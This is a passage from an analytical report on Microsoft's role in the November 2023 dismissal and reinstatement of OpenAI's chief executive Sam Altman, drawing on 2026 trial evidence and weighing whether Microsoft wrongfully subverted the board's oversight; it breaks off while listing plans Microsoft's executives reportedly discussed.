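# Microsoft's role in OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis: did it wrongfully override a safety check?

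## OpenAI's board and Microsoft's stake before November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Other investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was back under a new board. Whether Microsoft did wrong is still in dispute. Its critics say it overrode a safety check, because the decision was the directors' to make and Microsoft made it too damaging to uphold. Its defenders say a company with billions at stake may lawfully protect itself when its partner is falling apart. Both views rest on claims about what the directors had the power to do, whom they served, and what Microsoft had bought. Much of the private record came out in 2026 through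 a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### A charity in control of a business

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. They expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and did not want it to be Google. OpenAI later defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founders agreed that safety "should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal ruling that let much of Musk's suit go to trial.

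The legal form followed from that worry. The founding papers, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, set up a Delaware corporation without stock, organised for charitable purposes and not for private gain. It had no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote a director out. Under the bylaws of January 2016, the directors elected one another and could remove one another with or without cause. They also chose the officers, who served "at the pleasure of the Board". The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive at any time and for any reason, subject to any rights in an employment contract. The bylaws gave donors, investors and employees no say in these decisions.

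OpenAI's founders came to think they needed more computing power than donations could pay for. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes with capped returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without one could vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" the intellectual property it had developed from the nonprofit to the new company, so the board now governed the work through its control of a business rather than as the staff's direct employer.

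Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes, as the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. Usually only a fellow director or a state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. An investor who lost money because the directors protected the mission would therefore have had few legal grounds for complaint. The directors still owed duties of care and loyalty, as all directors do, but they had to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. They would have been failing in their job if they had kept a commercially successful chief executive who they believed was endangering the mission.

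### Six directors

Until the day of the dismissal, the board had six members. Three were founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

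The board had been larger earlier in 2023. A Wired article reposted by AIPressRoom lists three departures that year: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in January, Shivon Zilis (an employee of Musk's) in March, and former Republican congressman Will Hurd in July. Altman was correct when he told the US Senate in May that most of the directors were independent of the company, since outsiders then outnumbered insiders four to three. Hurd's exit left three of each, and no one filled the vacancies.

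Removing Altman required four of the six directors, so the outsiders needed one of the founders to join them, and Sutskever did. Under the 2016 bylaws, four directors could remove the other two by written consent, without a meeting or notice, and then dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. OpenAI may have amended those bylaws before 2023, but the power to dismiss by simple majority seems to have survived. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness at the 2026 trial, dates the end of that rule to October 2025. During the crisis, Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business also told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the board could in essence decide unilaterally.

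### The board as a safety check

A safety check is a person or body with the authority to stop or correct a developer for the sake of safety or its mission, even if that reduces profit. Safety researchers who can only advise do not qualify, because management may ignore them. Nor does a board that must put shareholders' returns first. OpenAI's directors formally met the definition because they could remove the CEO, their duty was to the mission, and they had no obligation to make a profit for investors.

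OpenAI's leaders promoted the structure in these terms for years. In its Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping it. A board that answered to shareholders could hardly have kept this promise. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff, treats the promise as a safeguard against racing, which means developing AI faster than a developer would think prudent if it had no rivals.

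In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, Altman presented OpenAI's structure as a reason to have confidence in the company. He cited the nonprofit's full control of the business, the caps on profit, the directors' duty to pursue safe and broadly beneficial AGI, and the board's independent majority. A month later he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) sets this remark beside his warnings about the technology's dangers. By his own account, then, the board's power to dismiss him was part of what made it acceptable for OpenAI to build dangerous systems with Microsoft's money.

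There is reason to doubt that OpenAI's executives valued the arrangement as highly in private. Brockman's personal notes from November 2017, which Musk's lawyers obtained, include the line "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to end the nonprofit's formal control. Microsoft therefore knew, well before the crisis, that the chief executive found the structure a nuisance. But OpenAI did not restructure until October 2025, and even then, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit kept control. So the directors who acted in November 2023 still held the authority that Altman had described to the Senate six months before.

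A more serious weakness was that the founding documents set out no procedure for halting a particular model or ordering more tests, although they gave the directors general control of the organisation. If management would not cooperate, the board's main recourse was the drastic step of dismissing them.

### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI began in 2016 with discounted computing. It became much closer in July 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment and signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement with both the nonprofit and the for-profit company. Microsoft invested in two more rounds, each with an amendment that widened its rights. The terms below come from the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

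| Date | Investment | Cap on Microsoft's return | Terms on computing and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer and becomes exclusive cloud supplier to both OpenAI entities; exclusive licence to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputing capacity; wider rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology |
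| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | More capacity again; expanded intellectual property rights |

The caps allowed Microsoft a twentyfold return on its first investment and a sixfold return on each of the others, well below the hundredfold limit for OpenAI's earliest backers. Together they still allowed a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, the figure that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave its board in a January 2023 memo. GeekWire, a technology news site that followed the 2026 trial, reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the projection in testimony and added that the return could as easily have been zero. Amy Hood, the finance chief, had told colleagues in July 2019 that a cap larger than most public companies was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected the main gains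 to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, whose revenue from OpenAI's success would not be capped. The caps therefore did little to weaken Microsoft's commercial motive, which they were meant to restrain.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and, in the words of its executive Michael Wetter, "zero voting rights". It could veto some business decisions but had no right to reverse a dismissal. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, one of more than 200 documents that GeekWire examined, describes "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so none of these decisions could pass without its approval. They included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. GeekWire's account of the list does not mention choosing directors or a chief executive.

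The licence also had a limit, which the board controlled. *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article from the week after the dismissal, explains that Microsoft's rights covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and that the directors would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. By deciding that it had, they could have excluded OpenAI's most valuable future systems from the licence. Few suppliers or investors of Microsoft's size accept such a term, and it gave Microsoft a lasting reason to care who the directors were.

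OpenAI had also plainly warned investors that its mission came before their returns. It announced in 2019 that everyone who invested in the partnership signed a statement, set in a purple box at the top of the paperwork, that its obligation to the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The wording had not softened by the year of the crisis. Aestas (2023), the company agreement of a related holding company, opens with a notice that the duty to OpenAI's mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" and that the company "may never make a profit". In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain quotes the same rule of precedence from the for-profit company's operating agreement. OpenAI also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

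The Aestas agreement was not Microsoft's own contract, but OpenAI's 2019 statement covered all investors, and Microsoft was by far the largest. It is fair to conclude that Microsoft accepted the risk of a board decision that cost it money. But the warning was about returns, and it contains no promise by investors to stand aside if the board acts against their interests. A reader could take it either as notice of a risk or as an undertaking to respect the board's judgement.

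### Authority on one side, resources on the other

By 2023 Microsoft was a strategic partner of OpenAI, in the sense that it funded the lab, supplied its computing and sold its products. This gave it more influence than an ordinary shareholder has, and that influence did not depend on votes. Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, needed to see that figure before the next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. This evidence is second-hand, and it became public among exhibits that Musk's lawyers had selected, but it fits what one would expect of a lab that needs billions of dollars and has one main source of them. In 2020, after Musk complained publicly that Microsoft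 had "essentially captured" OpenAI, Microsoft executives had discussed the impression that they were "effectively owning" it.

Microsoft had more leverage through computing. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines under an exclusive agreement, and Confino, writing in Fortune three days after the dismissal, called the power to withhold them Microsoft's "even bigger trump card". The board could not counter that power by passing a resolution. The Harvard Law Review chapter concludes that OpenAI's structure protected the board from shareholders, who in most companies are the threat to a social mission, but left it exposed to suppliers and to employees with a share in future profits. The chapter was written with hindsight, but the facts it relies on were in place by January 2023.

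Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams. He called this "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email he had worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. Microsoft had supplied IBM with software in the early years of the personal computer and then outgrown it. Microsoft's licence gave it some protection because it could keep using the models OpenAI had already built, but the licence did not give it the researchers who would build the next ones. Those researchers worked for OpenAI's for-profit company, and many held equity in it. The board had authority over their chief executive but could not make them stay.

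## What Microsoft and other investors did in November 2023

The best evidence of what Microsoft did comes from the texts and emails that its executives and Altman exchanged during the crisis. Musk's lawyers obtained many of these messages, but they chose which ones to file. Witnesses filled some of the gaps at the trial in May 2026, but they were recalling events from two and a half years earlier, and several had a stake in the verdict. It is harder to establish what the other investors did, because most of the evidence comes from press reports that relied on unnamed sources.

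### Friday 17 November: ten to fifteen minutes' notice

The directors told Mira Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, of their decision on Thursday night. On Friday she called Nadella and Kevin Scott to warn them, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to court filings that GeekWire examined. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". At noon Pacific time the board told Altman and published a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported from the trial that the directors had voted 4–0 to remove him.

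Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a say in the decision, as Toner confirmed in her testimony, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) live trial coverage for The Verge. Nadella testified that he had not known in advance and that a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

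Microsoft at first publicly accepted the change. The same day, Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, told customers that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need". He did not mention Altman, but said Microsoft remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team".

OpenAI's staff had already begun to leave. The board had removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers also resigned that night. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. His account appears to come from an email dated 7:31 on Sunday morning, according to *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Scott addressed it to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications,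 and offered to help him with "the timeline". The other recipients included Nadella, Smith and Hood. Scott was close to the events, but much of what he knew about OpenAI's staff must have come from other people.

### Saturday 18 November: a new subsidiary

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask if they could talk. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella asked him to call back afterwards and said he had "one idea."

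At 8:25 that evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft's lawyers had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named after the company's abbreviation for "responsible artificial intelligence". They could file the papers as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Smith wrote that the company was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head". Altman answered "kk".

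The trial testimony matches the texts. Nadella said Microsoft had completed the legal work within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that internal documents shown in court also dated the paperwork to 18 November.

By Saturday evening, while he was still negotiating his return to OpenAI, Altman knew that Microsoft was ready to set up a company for him. The public learned this about a day later. The texts do not show whether Altman told the directors.

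Microsoft also estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in a deposition. The sum would have matched employees' pay and their unvested equity, meaning the stakes in OpenAI that they had been promised but had not yet earned. It was almost twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and came to about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. The lower figure may have been a central estimate and the higher one a ceiling, but the published accounts do not make this clear or give the day on which Microsoft made the calculation.

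Press reports that Saturday described talks about Altman's return. Kahn (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that much of the push reportedly came from Microsoft, with support from other investors and from employees. The board was reportedly considering resigning as part of a deal. In a memo obtained by The Information, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company was "optimistic" about bringing Altman and the others back. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that Nadella had promised to support Altman whatever he did next. The texts released in 2026 support that report.

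### Sunday 19 November: the hiring offer

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. According to press reports, Nadella acted as mediator, several OpenAI executives pressed for a new board, and Microsoft tried to get a seat on it. The claim about the seat is doubtful, since Nadella said publicly that Microsoft did not want one, and the texts released so far contain no request for one.

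There is little sworn evidence about what Nadella asked of the directors. Atkins reported that Nadella denied at trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to Courthouse News, Nadella also testified that he had talked to board members but could not get clear answers about why they had fired Altman.

The directors were also considering other options. Toner testified that they discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI researchers, and having its chief executive, Dario Amodei, run OpenAI. Instead of reinstating Altman, they replaced Murati, who had wanted to rehire him, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

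Nadella said that night that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear and the new leadership. In the same statement, he announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead "a new advanced AI research team", and he promised to quickly give them the resources they needed. At trial, he described the move as a way to keep the group from starting or joining a rival company.

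In the announcement, Nadella did not say how many colleagues Microsoft would take or what it would pay them, and he did not mention a subsidiary. The full offer was broader. He testified that he had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who might leave, and the $25 billion estimate indicates that Microsoft was prepared to match what they stood to lose.

It is also unclear how far the hiring had gone. Altman wrote two days later that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening". But when a Bloomberg interviewer asked on Monday whether Altman was now a Microsoft employee, Nadella avoided the question (Jones 2023: *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft never had to carry out the plan to absorb the staff.

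### Monday 20 November: the staff letter

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the board. They wrote that the directors' conduct had made it obvious that the board was "incapable of overseeing" the company. They also accused the directors of telling senior managers that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

The signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join "the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary run by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman". They would do so "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They suggested directors such as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, who had left OpenAI's board that summer.

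In their letter, the staff were explicit about Microsoft's part in the threat: "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees." Nadella had not offered positions to all employees in his announcement the night before, so the assurance must have reached the staff some other way. They did not say in the letter who gave it.

Sources differ on the number of signatures, partly because employees kept adding their names. The first reports on Monday gave about 500. Later counts all show that nearly the whole company signed, and a commonly cited total is 745 of 770 employees. Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial mentions only "hundreds" who said they would leave for Microsoft. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, and he publicly apologised for his part in the decision.

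The letter shows that the staff knew of Microsoft's hiring offer and used it in their demands to the board. Employees who signed were still free to stay, because the letter said only that they "may choose" to resign, and some may not have wanted to work for Microsoft.

Nadella gave interviews the same day. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" at OpenAI. "Surprises are bad," he said, and he objected to changes happening without Microsoft "being in the loop". He did not commit when asked whether he wanted a board seat for himself or another Microsoft executive. He left open the possibility that Altman would return to OpenAI, and said Altman would be working with Microsoft wherever he was.

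Nadella also told the technology journalist Kara Swisher, in a podcast interview about the crisis, that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". At trial, Musk's lawyer presented this remark to him as a sign that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had been talking about technology and reassuring people that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed. Field and Lopatto reported his explanation that "below" referred to computing, "around" to the interface through which developers use the models, and "above" to products such as Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

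### The other investors

OpenAI's venture investors also wanted Altman back. Bloomberg reported that Thrive Capital and Microsoft were seeking his reinstatement, and The Information named Tiger Global Management and Sequoia Capital. According to Bloomberg, investors had drawn up a list of possible directors in case the board stepped down. Taylor was reportedly on it, so his name had come up before Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft on Tuesday. On Monday morning, The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* reported that investors still hoped Altman would return if the board resigned.

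Unlike Microsoft, these firms did not supply OpenAI's computing. Kahn judged that they had "far less potential influence" than Microsoft and that most of their influence came through OpenAI's employees. At the time of the dismissal, Thrive was leading a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their stakes to outside investors. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have made many employees rich.

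Kahn reported, without naming the firms, that investors were threatening to withdraw from the sale. Employees would then have lost the chance to sell at that price, which gave them a reason to leave, or threaten to leave, unless Altman came back. The investors could therefore put pressure on the board without approaching the directors. The Information later reported that the sale would go ahead now that Altman had returned.

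Jones wrote on Monday that shareholders who had fought to reinstate Altman were "even weighing legal action against the board of directors". She did not name the shareholders or the claim they would have brought. Investors had few legal grounds for suing a nonprofit's directors, though defending even a weak lawsuit could have taken the directors time and money. Altman was back the next day, and the shareholders did not sue.

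The evidence does not support treating the investors as one group. Kahn listed Khosla Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz, K2 Global and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation among OpenAI's backers, but did not link any of them to a particular threat. Altman also had help from people who were not acting as investors. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that he planned his return at his San Francisco house with Brian Chesky, chief executive of Airbnb, and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant.

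### Did Microsoft threaten to withhold computing?

The press began speculating that weekend that Microsoft might cut off OpenAI's computing. Kahn wrote on Sunday that Nadella "could threaten to cut off OpenAI's access to computing power" and hold back the next instalment of Microsoft's money until Altman was restored. Kahn cited a Semafor report that Microsoft had so far delivered only a fraction of the cash it had promised.

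Such a threat would have been serious, because specialised chips were too scarce for OpenAI to switch suppliers quickly. OpenAI might have been able to sue under the partnership agreement, but Kahn thought Microsoft could do significant damage before OpenAI's lawyers got to court.

But Kahn said only that Nadella could do this, not that he had. Neither the released messages nor the reported testimony contains such a threat. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to show that Microsoft had excessive influence over OpenAI, so they would have had good reason to use a threat if they had found one. Nadella repeatedly said in public that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership.

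This does not rule out a threat made by telephone, because Nadella spoke to board members during the crisis and no transcript of those calls is public. On the present evidence, Microsoft had the power to withhold computing but is not known to have threatened to do so.

### Tuesday 21 November: choosing a new board

By Tuesday morning the talks had turned to who would replace the directors. Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish", and later that a five-member board looked "reasonably positive". Shear was talking to the remaining directors. When Nadella asked who would be on the board, Altman answered that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was confirmed and the other seats were undecided. Altman then asked whether a particular person "would be ok with you", and Nadella said no.

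The first public version of the thread redacted the names of candidates who were not chosen. Most of those names became public on 11 May 2026, when Nadella testified and the court received a less redacted copy, which GeekWire described. The table lists the candidates on whom Microsoft's executives expressed the clearest views.

| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft's executives | Outcome |
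|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Scott: "strong strong no"; Nadella also opposed her | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon | Partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins; 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message | Not appointed |
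| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Smith suggested her as "solid, thoughtful, calm" | Not appointed |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott agreed | Not appointed |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Appointed in March 2024 |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith thought him too risky | Appointed in November 2023 |

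Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, Greene to Google and Gordon to Amazon.

Nadella also suggested Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Scott's longer list included Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch; Emilie Choi, president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; and Jeff Weiner, a former chief executive of LinkedIn. Scott also proposed himself, saying he could leave Microsoft for six months to do it, but added that he was "not really serious". Nadella gave the message a thumbs down. At trial, Nadella described his own suggestions as "mostly general business leaders".

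Altman had asked for these views. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his views and that Altman and other OpenAI insiders began the discussions. The messages support him at least on who was asking. Altman asked whether a candidate was acceptable to Microsoft, and later whether its executives could accept the whole arrangement. He was then neither OpenAI's chief executive nor one of its directors. The thread does not show what he passed on to the directors, or whether they knew he was consulting Microsoft.

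Altman eventually proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only old director who would stay. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the dismissal. Smith objected that Altman's future "would be decided by Larry", whom he called smart "but so mercurial". Altman said he would accept Summers. "it's bullshit but i want to save this," he wrote, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

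Altman then thanked the group for its "partnership and trust" and said he was keen to settle on a "long-term configuration you can really depend on". GeekWire's account puts the proposal in the evening but this message at 2:38 p.m., so the exact order of events that day is uncertain.

The new board only partly matched Microsoft's preferences. Neither of the people Nadella opposed joined, although the thread does not prove that his objection was the reason. Summers joined despite Smith's warning. Lopatto (2026) noted during Nadella's testimony that of the 14 people Microsoft suggested, only Desmond-Hellmann ever became a director. Microsoft had suggested none of the three members of the initial new board.

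### The settlement and the observer seat

OpenAI announced the agreement that night. Altman returned as chief executive. Taylor became chair of the new board, and Summers and D'Angelo were its other members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to the investigation.

The old board still made the formal decisions, and Microsoft had no vote in them. The board's members, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had "technically" appointed the new one, in Luciano-Adams's paraphrase.

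Microsoft welcomed the result. Nadella called the new board "a first essential step" towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Altman wrote that he was returning "with the new board and w satya's support".

On 29 November, in his first official message after returning as CEO, Altman announced that Microsoft would have an observer on the board. The observer could attend meetings and see confidential information but could not vote, including on the choice of directors, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). This addressed Nadella's complaint that Microsoft had not been kept informed. The new board was looking for six more members, and unnamed sources told Reuters that investors were unlikely to receive any of those seats. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024.

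## The case that Microsoft wrongfully overrode the board

Some critics have accused Microsoft of taking part in a coup. Others say more mildly that it had too much power over a charity. Few of them explain which duty it broke, and they need to, because companies hire from each other all the time without doing anything wrong. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The board had the right to dismiss Altman.
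2. Microsoft invested in OpenAI knowing this.
3. A company that accepts an oversight arrangement, and profits under it, has a duty not to subvert it.
4. Microsoft subverted the board's oversight in November 2023.
5. Microsoft had no sufficient justification for doing so.

If all five are true, Microsoft wrongfully overrode the board.

The least controversial step in the argument is that the board had the right to dismiss Altman. The argument does not need to show that the directors chose wisely, because a board can have the right to make a bad decision. The directors' stated reason was a lack of candour. Nadella agreed at trial that a lack of candour would be grounds to fire a chief executive, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*.

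There is also good evidence that Microsoft knew the terms. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an account by scholars of nonprofit law, everyone who invested in the 2019 partnership signed an agreement that the nonprofit's board would govern it in line with the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Microsoft became a limited partner that year, so it accepted the board's authority as well as the risk of losing money. Before the $10 billion investment of January 2023, Nadella complained to Hood, his finance chief, that Microsoft would spend so much and "not have control of destiny". He was worried about who owned the technology, but he plainly did not think Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

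### The duty not to subvert oversight

The argument depends most on the claim that Microsoft had a duty not to subvert the board. Subverting an oversight body here means trying to make its decision impossible to sustain by means other than persuasion or a right that the arrangement provides. The duty is fairly undemanding, since Microsoft did not have to agree with the directors or help them. It could still have criticised them in public, used its veto over major business decisions, declined to invest more and protected its own customers.

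The duty rests partly on good faith. A company that agrees to leave certain decisions to someone else has in effect also agreed not to make those decisions impossible. Suppose two firms send a dispute to an arbitrator, and the loser then hires away the winner's entire staff so that the award is worthless. Their contract may not forbid this, but the winner could fairly say that the loser never really accepted the arbitration.

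H. L. A. Hart proposed a related principle of fair play in 1955, which John Rawls developed. It holds that people who willingly take the benefits of a cooperative scheme should bear its burdens when their turn comes. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that nobody can create an obligation by pressing benefits on people who did not ask for them, but Microsoft sought the benefits it received. It pursued OpenAI's business from 2016, and in a slide deck from that August, which GeekWire describes, its staff hoped for a "halo effect" from the partnership and noted that OpenAI was a nonprofit with no need to generate a financial return. By 2023 Microsoft also had an exclusive cloud contract and the prospect of a $92 billion return. In exchange, it had to accept directors who did not work for investors.

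Microsoft could answer that it had already paid $13 billion for these benefits, and that accepting the board's authority is different from promising never to hire OpenAI's staff. Large companies with good lawyers usually write such promises down when they want them, and a court would be reluctant to add one they left out. A moral duty of good faith can go further than a contract. It forbids acts aimed at undoing a particular board decision, but it does not plausibly forbid self-protection that happens to weaken the directors.

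In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them, whether or not they have promised to. If OpenAI's board was such an institution, Microsoft would have had that duty largely regardless of what its contracts said.

However, Rawls was writing mainly about the basic structure of a society, such as its constitution and main economic arrangements, and he cautioned that his principles of justice might not suit private associations. A critic can reply that OpenAI, Inc. was not purely private, because it was a charity with legal privileges and a duty to serve the public, supervised by state attorneys general. Its directors were also doing work that no public body did, since in November 2023 no American agency had a general power to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

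This reply shows that the board's work mattered to the public, but not that the board was reasonably just. The directors chose one another, gave no detailed reasons for the dismissal and offered no appeal. And if a private body could become entitled to everyone's support by declaring a public mission, any company could do the same. Rawls's duty more plausibly applies to charity law, because that law is part of the basic structure of society. A duty to support charity law would forbid outsiders from bribing a charity's directors, but it probably would not forbid them from offering jobs to its staff.

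The board's purpose is a better reason to think Microsoft acted wrongly. OpenAI adopted its structure so that investors' returns would not decide how it developed AI, and Microsoft was the largest investor it restrained. If an investor may disable a check whenever it would lose money, the check works only when the investor does not mind the result. People object for the same reason when a company drops its auditor over an honest report, even if the company broke no rule.

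This argument applies to Microsoft because it chose to invest in a company under this board. Banks sometimes threaten to move abroad when regulators tighten the rules, and few people think they have a duty to stay. The argument doesn't imply that they do, because banks don't choose to have a regulator.

It is harder to explain how the directors were restraining Microsoft when they dismissed Altman, since they were disciplining their own chief executive. If they had declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, and so excluded its later systems from Microsoft's licence, a campaign by Microsoft to replace them would have been an attack on a check on Microsoft itself. In fact, Microsoft was closer to a third party with a great deal at stake. Critics can answer that investors influence a lab largely through its chief executive, so the power to remove him restrains them too. That is plausible when the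 directors dismiss him for putting commerce ahead of safety, but less so when they have other reasons. How well it fits Altman's case depends on why the directors acted and what Microsoft knew about their reasons.

Good faith and the board's purpose together support a limited duty. Microsoft should not have tried to reverse a decision it had agreed to leave to the directors unless it had something serious to protect and no other way to protect it.

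### A weaker charge and a stronger one

Critics who say that Microsoft broke this duty could mean that it showed too little regard for the board's authority, and that it should have waited, asked for reasons or offered help that did not favour one side. They could also be making the stronger charge that Microsoft set out to defeat the board's decision.

The evidence for the weaker charge is mixed. Nadella did ask for reasons, by his own account more than once, and he publicly kept Microsoft committed to the partnership. But Microsoft did not wait long for an answer. Its lawyers had a company ready for Altman about a day after the dismissal. Microsoft could hardly have waited weeks, because senior researchers had begun to resign on Friday night, but it might have been able to wait a few more days.

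Microsoft could also have helped in more neutral ways, such as limiting its offer to people who had already resigned, or offering money to help OpenAI keep its staff under whichever chief executive the board chose. It was willing to spend roughly $25 billion on moving the staff, but no comparable offer to the directors has come to light. Nadella testified that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", according to Luciano-Adams. A job offer to all of those employees seems unlikely to have done that, because it made them less dependent on OpenAI and so less likely to accept the board's decision.

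To prove the stronger charge, a critic needs evidence of purpose. The most direct evidence comes from a New Yorker report that The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, summarised. According to this account, Microsoft's executives discussed three plans on a video call after the dismissal:

- Plan A was to support Murati and see whether the board might reverse its decision or at least explain it.
- Plan B was to use Microsoft's "considerable leverage" to help get Altman reappointed and to replace board members.
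- Plan C was to hire Altman and his most talented colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

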